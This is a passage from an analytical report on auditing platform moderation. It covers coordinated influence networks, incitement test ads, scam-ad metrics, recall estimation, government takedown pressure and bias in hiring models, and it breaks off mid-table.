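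Genuine grassroots campaigns are a harder problem. If a union asks 5,000 members to post the same link and hashtag at 6 p.m., many pairs of members will have tiny p-values. The method correctly detects that they are not acting independently, but they are doing nothing wrong. *Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025) acknowledges that its TikTok method probably picks up a lot of organic activity. Popular apps also create accidental similarity, as *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) found. Chance adds more false alarms, since about 8,000 of 800,000 pairs of unrelated accounts would have a p-value below 0.01.

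Meta's rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour applies only when the people behind a network coordinate and use false identities to mislead others about who they are. A moderator who follows this rule would leave the union alone and remove a single operator posing as thirty worried mothers. But activists under a repressive government have good reasons to hide their identities, so a high similarity score alone should lead to an investigation, not a removal.

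### Influence networks that use AI

Every influence network in Meta's August 2026 report used some generative AI. An influence-for-hire operation based in Israel ran clusters of automated accounts that used AI to write comments suited to each post, which makes matching text across accounts a weaker clue to coordination. The comments boosted the operation's main accounts, an arrangement its operators called "Mother-Child". Meta removed 1,044 Instagram accounts and 215 Facebook accounts. About 248,000 accounts followed the Instagram accounts, although some of those followers may also have been fake.

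A sophisticated network may reach few people. A Russian operation invented a think tank, the International Burke Institute, and staffed it with fictitious analysts who had AI-generated photos, videos and research articles. It attracted about 200 followers each on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta found it only after a tip from OpenAI. Another network, run from France and Spain, probably for Russian clients, had pages with about 184,200 followers. It first built a real audience with patriotic ads that avoided politics, then introduced political posts.

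Meta concludes that behavioural detection still works against AI-enabled networks, but its evidence consists of networks it caught. A network that imitated independent people well enough to escape detection would not be in Meta's report.

### Myanmar and Ethiopia

In August 2017 Myanmar's military began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. The UN's fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hate, and called the company's response slow and ineffective. It did not measure how much violence the posts had caused, but asked for an independent examination of that question. Amnesty International concluded in its 2022 report *The Social Atrocity* that Facebook's algorithms had promoted hatred of the Rohingya and that Meta had contributed substantially to the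 abuses.

In August 2018, a year after the violence began, Facebook removed 46 pages and 12 accounts that posed as independent sources of news and opinion while pushing the Myanmar military's messages. More reviewers who could read Burmese would have caught more of the open incitement, but exposing these pages required evidence about who ran them.

Two women have sued Meta in the United States, alleging that Facebook's algorithms contributed to the destruction of their villages. They have asked a federal appeals court to rehear the case, and Meta opposes the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

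The best-known Ethiopian case involves less hidden coordination. In October 2021, during the war in Tigray, Facebook posts identified the chemistry professor Meareg Amare as Tigrayan and linked him to the Tigray People's Liberation Front. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) recounts that on 3 November, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home and shot him dead. In *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world* (2026), his son Abrham says that the posts included his father's photo and home address, and that Facebook did nothing when he repeatedly asked it to remove them. The war and the comments underneath made the posts dangerous, even though a post that gives a man's ethnicity and address may contain no slur or explicit threat.

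Gathimba argues that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts because removals would have reduced engagement. If so, translation and better classifiers would not have been enough to get those posts removed. No court has yet ruled on whether Meta is responsible.

Abrham Meareg, former Amnesty researcher Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional research organisation, sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022. They want a restitution fund of $2.4 billion, according to allAfrica's *Amnesty Welcomes Kenya Court Ruling Allowing $2.4b Lawsuit Against Meta*. In April 2025 the High Court ruled that it could hear the case because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the plaintiffs sued. Amnesty International (2025) reported that the court asked the Chief Justice to appoint a panel of judges and that Meta sought permission to appeal. Nearly four years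 after the case began, the parties were still arguing about procedure, and the court was due to hear Meta's objection to new evidence on 12 November 2026.

### Test ads that incite violence

A simpler way to check a platform's filters is to submit content that plainly breaks its rules. Global Witness, a campaign group, does this with ads, because platforms review them before publication and the group can cancel them before anyone sees them. In 2022 it submitted eight ads in Burmese that incited violence, and Facebook approved all eight. SHOOTonline reported that Facebook also approved 12 ads calling for the murder of Amhara, Oromo and Tigrayan people in Ethiopia.

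Other platforms have failed similar tests. Facebook, TikTok and YouTube approved test ads in South Africa that called on the police to kill foreigners (Global Witness, 2023). In a later Global Witness test about women journalists, X and the same three platforms approved violent ads. Results were more mixed in tests of election disinformation in the United States. In 2022 TikTok approved 90% of the test ads and YouTube rejected them all, according to Global Witness' *Facebook and TikTok fail to block deceptive ads*. In an October 2024 test TikTok still approved four ads, but Facebook had improved, Fortune (2024) reported.

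Meta has objected that one such test used a small sample and that the ads never went live, so later checks had no chance to catch them (Irish Examiner, *Hateful 'burn all gays' ads approved for publication*). The first objection is weak when every ad gets through. If the ads were independent tests, a filter that caught 31% of such ads would miss eight in a row only about 5% of the time. The second objection is fair, because these tests measure only the first stage of ad review. They also provide little evidence about ordinary posts, which don't usually wait for approval.

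Testers should also submit harmless ads on the same subjects. YouTube's perfect score in 2022 could mean that it recognised disinformation, or that it rejected almost any election ad from an unfamiliar account.

### Scam ads and the trouble with removal counts

Reuters obtained internal Meta documents on scam advertising and published its findings in November and December 2025 (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but did not give it.

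The documents show how a threshold can let scammers keep advertising after the software has flagged them. Meta banned advertisers only if its systems estimated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud, and it charged suspicious advertisers below that threshold more for ads. If the scores were calibrated, 800 of every 1,000 advertisers with a score of 80% would be fraudsters, and all 800 could keep advertising at the higher price. Stone said that the higher prices were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

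A high threshold also protects honest advertisers, so it does not prove bad faith. The documents contain stronger evidence that revenue influenced enforcement. In early 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, although Stone denied that this was a hard limit. In China, a special team cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of ad revenue in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team and shelved other measures that had worked in tests, and the share rose to about 16% by mid-2025. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary. Even so, these decisions are much better evidence of a conflict between accuracy and the operator's interest than a large number of missed ads would be.

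Meta has said publicly that it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. But in December 2024 it estimated internally that it was showing users 15 billion high-risk scam ads a day. Nobody can use these numbers to calculate recall, the share of scam ads that Meta caught, because the first counts ads and the second counts viewings of ads. Meta could block millions of ads that nobody saw while a much smaller number ran for weeks and produced most of the viewings. The 92% is a share of removals, so it would be the same if Meta had missed ten times as many ads.

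Even two counts of removals may not be comparable. Meta's figures imply that it took down about 13 million scam ads after someone had reported them. Debunk.org, a Lithuanian disinformation centre, estimated that its reports led to the removal of 5.9 million ads in 2025, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026). One small organisation is unlikely to have prompted almost half of the removals. More likely, Debunk.org included ads that disappeared along with a page, while Meta left them out.

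A rising count of removals doesn't show that abuse is falling. Facebook acted against 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Over the same period, its estimate of the share of daily users who were fake rose from 4% to 5%, according to Meta's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*. A low count can also mislead. When Meta had no classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew, it could have removed few Hebrew posts even if many were hostile.

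Removal counts also leave out harm that the rules don't cover. Police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff decided that only 23% broke the company's rules, so enforcing them perfectly would have left the other 77% online.

### Mass reporting

In mass reporting, an organised group files many complaints about a legitimate post or account to get it removed. If the attack succeeds, the platform makes both kinds of error. It wrongly removes the post or account, and it misses harm by leaving up the accounts that abused the complaint system. In December 2021 Meta said it had removed a network in Vietnam that filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against critics of the government.

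Coordinated complaints can get an acceptable post removed even if the platform doesn't base its decision on the number of complaints. Suppose each complaint triggers a new review, and each review has an independent 5% chance of wrongly removing the post. After ten reviews, there is about a 40% chance that the post has been removed.

Ignoring complaints would be worse. According to estimates in a 2023 document that Reuters saw, users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96%. A Canadian air force recruiter whose Facebook account was hijacked estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports about it. The account stayed up for more than a month, and scammers used it to defraud several of the recruiter's colleagues.

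Platforms can apply network detection to complaints by linking accounts that repeatedly report the same targets and comparing the overlap with what chance would produce. They can then count 300 complaints from a tight cluster as one. But people under attack often complain together. If Meareg Amare's relatives and colleagues had all reported the posts about him, they could have looked like an organised group. Platforms should therefore give less weight to the number of complaints from a cluster, but still have a reviewer judge whether the post breaks a rule.

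### Estimating recall when the missed cases are unseen

A platform can estimate recall, the share of rule-breaking posts it removes, by checking a random sample of the posts it leaves up. Suppose it correctly removes 80,000 posts in a month and leaves up 100 million. Reviewers check 10,000 of the remaining posts and find three that break a rule, which suggests that about 30,000 violations remain and recall is 73%. With only three cases, though, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 48% to 93%. If reviewers checked 100,000 posts and found 30 violations, the interval would narrow to about 65% to 80%.

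Published prevalence figures rarely allow this calculation, because they usually measure the share of views, not the number of posts. They can also shift when a platform changes how its reviewers label the samples, as Meta's did in 2025. Reviewers who see isolated posts will miss coordinated campaigns, just as the classifier does, so the auditor needs to sample accounts and give reviewers each account's history, connections and technical data.

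Tests that use planted violations avoid the problem of unseen cases, because the tester knows how many violations were planted. But they measure recall only for the kind of material planted. A platform that catches crude incitement in an ad may still miss a network of accounts that post politely.

A third method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. Biologists mark some animals, release them, and count how many marked ones are in a second catch. An auditor can apply the same method with two independent detectors. In an invented example, a platform's software finds 600 scam accounts, and a separate team finds 200 without knowing which ones the software flagged.

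| | Team found | Team missed |
|---|---|---|
| Software found | 120 | 480 |
| Software missed | 80 | About 320 (estimated) |

The software found 120 of the team's 200 accounts, so its estimated recall is 60%. If it found 600 accounts in all, the total is about 600/0.6, or 1,000. The software and the team would then have found 680 different accounts between them, leaving about 320 that neither found.

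This works only if the detectors are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose there are 500 easy accounts and 500 hard ones. The software catches 90% of the easy accounts and 10% of the hard ones, while the team catches 60% and 10%. The software would then find about 275 of the team's 350 accounts, so its recall would appear to be 79% when it is actually 50%. Shared tips make the overestimate worse. If the platform removes accounts before the team can look for them, the overlap will be too small and recall will look too low. Letting the team search a copy of the data saved before the removals prevents this. Someone also has to check both lists for false positives before anyone estimates recall.

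The audit should report recall both by account and by network, along with an estimate of how many people each missed network reached. A platform that finds one network of 575,000 accounts but misses 99 networks of 50 accounts each has a recall of 99% by account and 1% by network.

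## How to tell political pressure from ordinary error

A platform can wrongly remove posts, or miss harmful ones, without any political pressure. But governments do press platforms to change what they remove, and sometimes they succeed. To tell whether pressure explains a particular pattern of errors, an investigator has to know how that pressure could have affected the system and what evidence it would leave.

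### How power reaches a moderation system

Political pressure is most visible when it takes the form of a legal order. If a post allegedly breaks a country's law but not Meta's rules, Meta may block it only in that country (geoblocking). Meta's *Content Restrictions Based on Local Law* counts these blocks every half-year.

A government can also report a post informally, as a breach of the platform's own rules. This can achieve more than a legal order, because a post that breaks Meta's rules comes down everywhere. It is also harder for outsiders to notice, since Meta leaves these removals out of its count of local-law restrictions. In August 2026 Saudi Arabia asked Meta to restrict 183 accounts, pages and profiles, some belonging to media and activist organisations. According to Meta's *Content Restrictions Case studies*, the company removed 92 for breaking its own rules and blocked the other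 91 in Saudi Arabia. Only those 91 belong in the local-law count, although Meta acted on all 183.

Lists of banned organisations can favour one side even when moderators apply them consistently. Meta lists Iran's Revolutionary Guard as a dangerous organisation, so a post praising its missile launches can break the rules. The Intercept's *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* points out that Meta has no such rule against praising the US or Israeli armed forces. Meta has long said that US sanctions law sometimes requires it to remove content about listed groups. Legal scholars reply that the law concerns material support and gives little basis for removing political speech.

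Meta's cross-check programme gives some powerful users extra protection from having their posts removed. When a first check finds that a listed user's post breaks a rule, the post can stay up while further reviewers look at it. An ordinary user's post would usually come down immediately. The programme covered 5.8 million users in 2020, according to papers leaked in 2021. The Oversight Board found in 2022 that the extra review took more than five days on average, and that the programme was designed more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights. Cross-check prevents some wrongful removals, but only for listed users, and it leaves harmful posts up while they are attracting the most attention.

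Platform employees who deal with governments can also flag posts internally. The Intercept's *Meta's Israel Policy Chief Tried to Suppress Pro-Palestinian Instagram Posts* describes how Jordana Cutler, a former adviser to Benjamin Netanyahu, flagged at least four posts by Students for Justice in Palestine, a campus protest group, including one that promoted a reading list. Meta replied that a separate team decides what to do with flagged posts, regardless of who flagged them. Ashraf Zeitoon, who used to run Facebook's policy work in the Middle East and North Africa, doubted this because his own reports had gone straight to the top. Meta would not say what happened to the posts, so the documents prove that Cutler could flag them but not that Meta did what she wanted. Facebook's policy head for India, Ankhi Das, resigned in 2020 after the Wall Street Journal reported that she had lobbied for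 hate speech rules to be enforced unevenly, in a way that benefited the ruling party.

Whoever controls the company can rewrite the rules, replace the people who enforce them or change how the software ranks posts without asking anyone, so an investigator may find no request.

### How a request could become automatic enforcement

Past removals can also become training data, so a government's requests could influence decisions about posts it has never seen. In an invented example, a platform has 1,000 labelled posts that contain a certain phrase, and reviewers decided that 200 of them broke a rule. A simple classifier trained on these posts gives a new post with the phrase a score of about 0.2, far below the removal threshold of 0.9.

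A government then reports 7,000 other posts containing the phrase. The platform removes them all and stores each one as an example of a violation. The next version of the classifier learns from 8,000 posts, 7,200 of them labelled as violations, so it gives the phrase a score of 0.9. The software now removes new posts with the phrase automatically, and the government no longer has to report them. If the platform also trains later versions on these automatic removals, they reinforce the error.

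A real classifier uses much more than one phrase, so the effect would be less clear-cut. The platform can prevent this effect by recording which labels came from government requests and having reviewers who don't know the source recheck those posts before training.

The general mechanism is well established, since platforms routinely train models on reviewers' decisions. The claim that it happened with Israeli requests is less well supported. It comes from Meta whistleblowers who spoke to the investigative outlet Drop Site News in 2025. Portside reprinted the article, *Leaked Data Reveals Massive Israeli Campaign To Remove Pro-Palestine Posts*. The whistleblowers said that people normally review government requests and Meta trains its AI on their decisions, but that Meta skipped the human review for Israel's requests and still used the removals for training. Other people inside Meta told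 Drop Site that the leaked information was authentic. But the article does not compare a classifier trained with these removals to one trained without them, which would be necessary to show an effect.

The leaked data also include an estimate that Meta's expanded automation removed or suppressed an additional 38.8 million posts after October 2023. Retraining could have contributed, but so could a war that led people to post more violent material, or a change in Meta's thresholds. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2023 that Meta had lowered, from 80% to 25%, the certainty its software needed before hiding comments from the Palestinian territories. Such a change takes effect immediately and requires no new training data.

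India has a simpler and much better documented way of turning one request into many removals. Since 20 February 2026, its rules have required platforms to automatically block identical copies of flagged posts, which hash matching can do without training a model. Zahra reported in *Meta’s content restrictions in India surge 131-Fold to 54.4 Lakh* that Meta restricted 5.44 million items there in the first half of 2026, up from 41,400 in the previous six months. Meta attributed most of the restrictions to automated compliance and said that individual orders had not risen at the same rate.

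### Israel's requests to Meta

According to the leaked data that Portside republished, Meta granted 94% of Israel's takedown requests after 7 October 2023. It removed more than 90,000 posts, taking an average of 30 seconds. Nearly all the requests alleged terrorism or incitement, and all used the same complaint text, whatever the posts contained. Each request linked to about 15 items on average. Only 1.3% of the requests concerned users in Israel, whereas 95% of Brazil's requests concerned users in Brazil.

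Meta (2025) strongly disagreed with the allegations, especially that its staff were biased. It said it first checks whether a post breaks its own rules and, if the post doesn't, does a legal review and then considers human rights. A person couldn't watch most videos and consider their context within thirty seconds, but software could recognise a copy of a video that Meta had already banned. The speed of the removals alone therefore doesn't show whether they were correct.

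In June 2026 The Intercept reported on newer internal documents about the war with Iran. Israel had asked Meta to remove posts that mourned Ayatollah Khamenei, supported Iran's retaliatory attacks or showed where Iranian missiles had landed. Some requests claimed only that the posts broke Meta's rules, not that they broke Israeli law. These requests also reused the wording about the October 2023 attack from requests made during the war in Gaza. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, took the repeated wording as a sign that the officials did not expect a careful review, though an office that sends thousands of requests might use a template even if it expected one.

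Meta granted some of the requests but did not say how many. Its spokesman said that anyone can report a post and that Meta judges every report by the same policies. A source told The Intercept that Meta had so far declined Israel's most ambitious demand, a blanket rule restricting images of war damage on Israeli territory.

### India's requests to X

X received 29,118 removal requests from the Indian government between January and June 2025 and complied with 26,641 of them, or 91%. LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC* reports that X volunteered these figures in court to rebut a judge's finding that it meant to defy Indian law. X thus offered its high compliance rate as evidence of good behaviour, although Meta's critics treat a similar rate, 94%, as evidence of capture.

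X's case is about Sahyog, an Indian government portal through which officials send takedown notices to platforms. X argues that Indian law has only one procedure for blocking posts, section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which requires a reasoned order on narrow grounds. Officials who use the portal rely instead on section 79, which says when a platform is protected from liability for what its users post. X says a government memorandum of October 2023 authorised thousands of officials to use section 79 in this way, and that they have used it against political criticism, news reports and parody.

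Legal challenges to the Indian government's Sahyog portal are unresolved. In September 2025 a single judge of the Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge. He held, among other things, that X could not claim a free speech violation because the constitution gives that right only to Indian citizens (South First, *Karnataka HC seeks Union government’s response on X Corp’s petition*, 2026). X appealed. On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court paused four cases about the portal while it considered a government request that it take them over (Bar and Bench, *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*). X and the news group DigiPub brought the two cases in Karnataka. The comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani brought the other two in Bombay, where the High Court adjourned them indefinitely in September (Free Press Journal, *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal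 Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*).

An investigator can learn more from individual notices than from the compliance rate. Singh, in *Bid to eliminate the messenger*, describes two notices that X forwarded to the freelance journalist Sachin Gupta. One asked for the removal of a video in which a Hindu nationalist activist announced plans to perform a ritual at an Islamic seminary. Gupta said that police inspectors had sent the notices and that the inspectors' superiors told him they knew nothing about them. In October 2026 the Punjab and Haryana High Court set aside a police notice against a news network's Facebook page because the officer lacked the authority to issue it. The court also ruled that users must receive copies of such notices (Mehta, *Social Media Users Must Get Copies Of Content Blocking Orders*).

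Sometimes a notice that appears to come from an official is sent by an impostor. Two Indian digital rights groups went to court over notices, apparently from the Delhi police, that sought action against their X accounts. webindia123's *Delhi HC disposes of IFF, SFLC pleas* (2026) reports that X investigated and concluded that an impostor had sent them. The groups could challenge the notices only because X had told them about the notices. Platforms now have less time to detect fake notices, since India cut the deadline for complying with government orders from 36 hours to three hours in February 2026.

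### Why a compliance rate proves so little

A compliance rate depends on both how many of the posts broke a rule and how the platform treated the rest. In the table below, a platform receives 1,000 requests from each of two invented governments.

| | Careful government | Careless government |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that broke a rule, all removed | 940 | 600 |
| Posts that broke no rule | 60 | 400 |
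| Of these, removed anyway | 0 | 340 |
| Compliance rate | 94% | 94% |

The platform is entirely independent of the first government and defers to the second in 85% of the cases where it should refuse. To tell these situations apart, an auditor has to draw one random sample of posts that a government asked the platform to remove and another of posts that ordinary users reported, then give both to reviewers who don't know who reported each post. If the platform wrongly removes 10% of harmless posts after a user's report and 85% after a government's, the difference is good evidence of deference. If both figures are 85%, the platform is just bad at reviewing reports.

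A company could publish part of this evidence itself by reporting why it removed content after government requests. Automattic, the owner of Tumblr, received 171 government orders and requests in the first half of 2025 and removed content in 89% of cases, not far below the rates for Meta and X. By its own account, it removed content in 85% of cases because the content broke its policies, and in only 4% because of the demand alone. This split is only as reliable as the company's reading of its policies. Meta already publishes the number of requests from EU member states, including those that cite Meta's own rules, in reports that EU law requires.

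An audit of this kind can't detect a one-sided rule, such as the one on praise for the Revolutionary Guard, so the auditor has to ask separately who wanted the rule and why the platform adopted it.

Rejected requests are useful evidence because they show that a platform can refuse and which requests it refuses. In August 2026, Vietnam demanded that Meta restrict 100 pages and profiles linked to activists and political groups abroad, and threatened to restrict Meta's services if it refused. Meta found that none broke its rules. It temporarily blocked 23 in Vietnam and left the other 77 alone, according to its published case studies. That 23% is far below the 94% reported for Israel, but it doesn't prove that Vietnam has less influence. A government that expects to be refused may ask for more than it wants, and all 23 blocks were concessions to the law or the threat.

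That same month, Vietnam made a demand that is nearly a textbook case of political pressure. Its Ministry of Public Security told Meta to adjust the algorithms of Threads, Meta's text-based social network, to limit the spread of posts about a traffic incident in 2025. Meta found that the posts broke no rule and did not qualify for reduced distribution. It still removed the topics from the Trending Now list in Vietnam, saying it did so to keep Threads available there. Users could still see the posts in their feeds and search for them. It is rare for the demand, the threat, the change and the reason all to be on record.

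### Counts of local-law restrictions

The largest published numbers are the least useful for detecting political pressure. Meta restricted more than 84.6 million items under local laws in the second half of 2024, 35 million in the first half of 2025 and just over 27 million in the second half of 2025. The total has hardly changed since. Meta says the falls came mainly from fewer automated geoblocks in Indonesia, where the law requires it to block gambling content without waiting for a request.

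| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 27.8 million | 27.1 million |
| Indonesia | over 27 million | 20.6 million |
| India | 41,400 | 5.44 million |

According to Meta's *Indonesia*, about 24,000 of the 27 million items, fewer than one in a thousand, followed reports from the communications ministry, and those reports concerned illegal gambling and the sale of regulated goods. The total mostly reflects a gambling law and the software that enforces it, so ranking countries by these totals would wrongly make Indonesia look like by far the world's most aggressive censor of Facebook.

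The surge in India also doesn't show in the steady worldwide total. The Indian items include online gaming and harassment as well as alleged threats to national sovereignty, so their number doesn't measure political censorship. Investigators would need to know how many separate orders there were, who issued them and what the original posts said. Affected users often can't supply this information. Meta usually tells people which state authority had their post restricted, but it doesn't do so in India or six other places, mainly because of legal obligations and regulatory considerations.

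### The American dispute

American conservatives have complained for years that platforms suppress their views, and under President Biden they accused the government of making platforms do it. In May 2022 the attorneys general of Missouri and Louisiana sued over federal contacts with platforms, in the case that became Murthy v. Missouri. The trial judge, Terry Doughty, sided with them. The Missouri Attorney General still cites Doughty's findings that the White House exerted "unrelenting pressure" on tech companies and that virtually all the speech suppressed was conservative.

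Critics think the judge misread the evidence. Masnick, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, points to an angry email from a Biden official to Instagram, which the judge quoted as proof of coercion. The official was complaining that Biden's own account had stopped gaining followers. An appeals court cut back most of the judge's order, and in 2024 the Supreme Court threw out the case because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not shown the link between the officials and their own injuries that they needed in order to sue. The majority noted that platforms had strengthened their moderation policies before the officials got involved and had often used their own judgement. It did not rule on whether the officials had violated the First Amendment.

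The evidence that the pressure existed is stronger than the evidence that it changed particular decisions. Mark Zuckerberg wrote to Congress in August 2024 that senior Biden officials had "repeatedly pressured" Meta to censor some posts about COVID-19, including humour and satire. He called the pressure wrong, but said the decisions to remove posts were Meta's own.

In March 2026 the Trump administration settled *Missouri v. Biden*. The agreement bars the Surgeon General and two federal agencies from coercing platforms to remove content, according to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. The Justice Department (2026) presented the deal as a defence of free speech and pointed to the trial court's finding that officials had probably caused platforms to ban some of the plaintiffs. But Particle News reports that the order lasts ten years and protects only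 the individual plaintiffs' accounts and the official accounts of the two plaintiff states. Agencies may still tell a platform that a post is wrong if they don't threaten the platform. The settlement is weak evidence about what happened under Biden, since the Trump administration already shared the plaintiffs' view.

Conservatives also point to unequal penalties. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 election. By the middle of 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of those who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and 4.5% of those who had shared a pro-Biden one. But the Trump supporters had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. This was true even when the researchers used only Republicans' ratings of the sites, so bias among liberal fact-checkers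 is unlikely to explain the result. A politically neutral rule against misinformation could therefore have produced unequal suspensions.

The researchers could not see why Twitter had suspended each account, so the study does not prove that Twitter was neutral. It also does not address some conservatives' objections to the choice of rules. In October 2020, Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop under its policy on hacked material, and its chief executive soon admitted that this had been wrong.

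On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, relax its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, and stop using software to search for less serious violations. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said that the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and that Meta was making too many mistakes. Trump had previously threatened to imprison him, and when a reporter asked whether Meta was responding to such threats, Trump said "probably". The timing is consistent with Meta yielding to the new president, but also with Meta having disliked the old rules and dropping them when it would face less political backlash, and both may be true.

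Meta made a smaller change in March 2026, when it said it would remove content about QAnon, a pro-Trump conspiracy movement, and Antifa, a loose left-wing movement, if a post also contained signs of a threat. Trump had signed an order designating Antifa a domestic terrorist organisation six months earlier, so Meta may have added the name to please him. The written rule treats the two movements alike, but Meta could still apply it unevenly, depending on what its systems count as a threat.

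### Swap the political side

The best way to tell political pressure from ordinary error is to test pairs of posts that differ only in their politics. A tester could write "Antifa should be waiting outside the courthouse tomorrow", replace "Antifa" with "QAnon", and compare the decisions. The test needs many different sentences, because a classifier may react to one word for reasons unrelated to politics. If the true removal rates are 10% for one side and 15% for the other, the tester needs about 700 posts per side to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level.

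The platform can run such a test privately on its own models. Outsiders can submit the pairs as test ads, as Global Witness did with incitement. Publishing them as ordinary posts from fake accounts would break the platform's rules and could frighten people.

Some swaps aren't fair because the two groups aren't equivalent. Antifa and QAnon, for example, have different histories of violence, so a reviewer might reasonably interpret the same sentence differently depending on which group it names. Independent judges from both political camps should therefore rate the pairs beforehand and discard those they don't consider equivalent. In a test about the war with Iran, a tester could take a post praising a missile strike and replace the Revolutionary Guard with the Israeli army. If moderators treated the two versions differently, that might only reflect Meta's list of dangerous organisations, so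 the tester would also need posts that mention no listed group to learn whether moderators favour one side as well.

### Compare what happened before and after

Pressure has to come before the change it supposedly caused, so an investigator should record the dates of demands, elections and changes of ownership, and check whether decisions on the affected topic changed more than decisions on other topics. Suppose a platform removes 8 of every 1,000 posts about immigration before an election and 4 of every 1,000 afterwards. If removals of posts about health products fell from 8 to 7 per 1,000 over the same period, a general loosening probably explains about one of the four fewer removals per 1,000 immigration posts. The other three need an explanation specific to immigration.

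A platform's moderation decisions may change because people began to post different things. To rule this out, the platform can run the same saved posts through the old and new versions of its system. This requires the old models, thresholds and instructions to reviewers, so regulators or auditors who suspect political pressure should ask the platform early on to preserve them.

The claims about X show why an earlier baseline matters. Since Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, critics have accused it of favouring the right. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2022) used data from 2020 and found that the platform's ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. A tilt to the right today would therefore not by itself show that Musk introduced it. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) found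 that views of Musk's own posts rose sharply around 13 July 2024. A gunman shot at Trump that day and Musk endorsed Trump, so interest in Musk's posts might have jumped without any change to the algorithm.

The change in how X handles government demands is clearer. The news site Rest of World reported in 2023 that the company had fully complied with more than 80% of them in Musk's first six months as owner, up from about half in the year before. A change in company policy is a more likely explanation than governments starting to send better-founded requests at exactly that time.

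TikTok's case is harder to judge. In January 2026 a joint venture with American investors, including the software company Oracle, took over its US business. Within days users complained that videos critical of the Trump administration were getting no views, and the company blamed a power failure at a data centre. If a power failure was the cause, videos on other subjects, such as cooking, uploaded in the same hours should also have been affected, and the problem should have ended when the servers recovered. TikTok could let others check its explanation by publishing view counts by topic for the weeks before and after the change of ownership.

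## How past discrimination gets into a hiring model

A hiring model can discriminate without any outside pressure on the employer, because it learns from past decisions by the employer's own staff. Bias can enter through who sees the job advertisement, how success is defined, who is in the data, which variables act as proxies for protected traits, and where the cut-off is set.

### Who sees the job

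Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) point out in *Hiring as Exploration* that job platforms such as LinkedIn and ZipRecruiter use machine learning to decide which applicants to recommend for a vacancy. A similar model could decide who sees the vacancy. Suppose a platform shows an engineering job mainly to people who resemble those who clicked on such jobs before, and therefore reaches 600 of 1,000 qualified men but only 300 of 1,000 qualified women. If one in ten of each group applies, the employer gets 60 men and 30 women. It interviews half of the men and half of the women, and truthfully reports a selection-rate ratio of 1. The ratio covers only people who applied, so an auditor also needs the platform's figures on who saw the job.

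### What counts as success

In an invented example of label bias, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to an employer over several years, and 30% of each group are qualified. The managers hire 80% of the qualified men, 50% of the qualified women and nobody else.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 300 | 300 |
| Hired | 240 | 150 |
| Qualified but rejected | 60 | 150 |

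A model that predicts "hired" learns rates of 24% for men and 15% for women, a ratio of 0.625, although the two groups are equally qualified. The model could still be perfectly calibrated, because a calibration test would compare its scores with the same biased decisions. A model that predicted "qualified" would learn a rate of 30% for both groups, but the employer has no record of who was qualified.

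### Who is missing from the data

The employer might try to avoid this problem by predicting job performance, but it has performance records only for the 390 people it hired. All of them were qualified, so the records show men and women doing equally well, and a model can't learn from them how unqualified applicants differ from qualified ones.

Among the applicants the managers rejected, 150 of the 850 women (18%) were qualified, compared with 60 of the 760 men (8%). This difference is the evidence of discrimination, but the employer can't see it because it never saw any of these applicants work. Researchers call this lack of outcome data the selective labels problem, and lenders have it too.

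One solution is to give a skills test to a random sample of rejected applicants. If this employer tested 200 rejected men and 200 rejected women, it would expect to find about 16 qualified men and 35 qualified women. That gap would be good evidence that its managers had set a higher bar for women.

### Proxies and the cut-off

Deleting the gender field may not remove the bias. Suppose, generously, that a model can tell from a CV who is qualified, and that 180 of the 300 qualified women mention a women's college or club. The table compares three models trained on the managers' decisions, each with a cut-off score of 0.6 for an interview.

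| What the model uses | Scores of qualified men | Scores of qualified women | Interviews | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification and gender | 0.80 | 0.50 | 300 men, 0 women | 0 |
| Qualification and women's college or club | 0.71 | 0.50 for 180 women, 0.71 for 120 | 300 men, 120 women | 0.4 |
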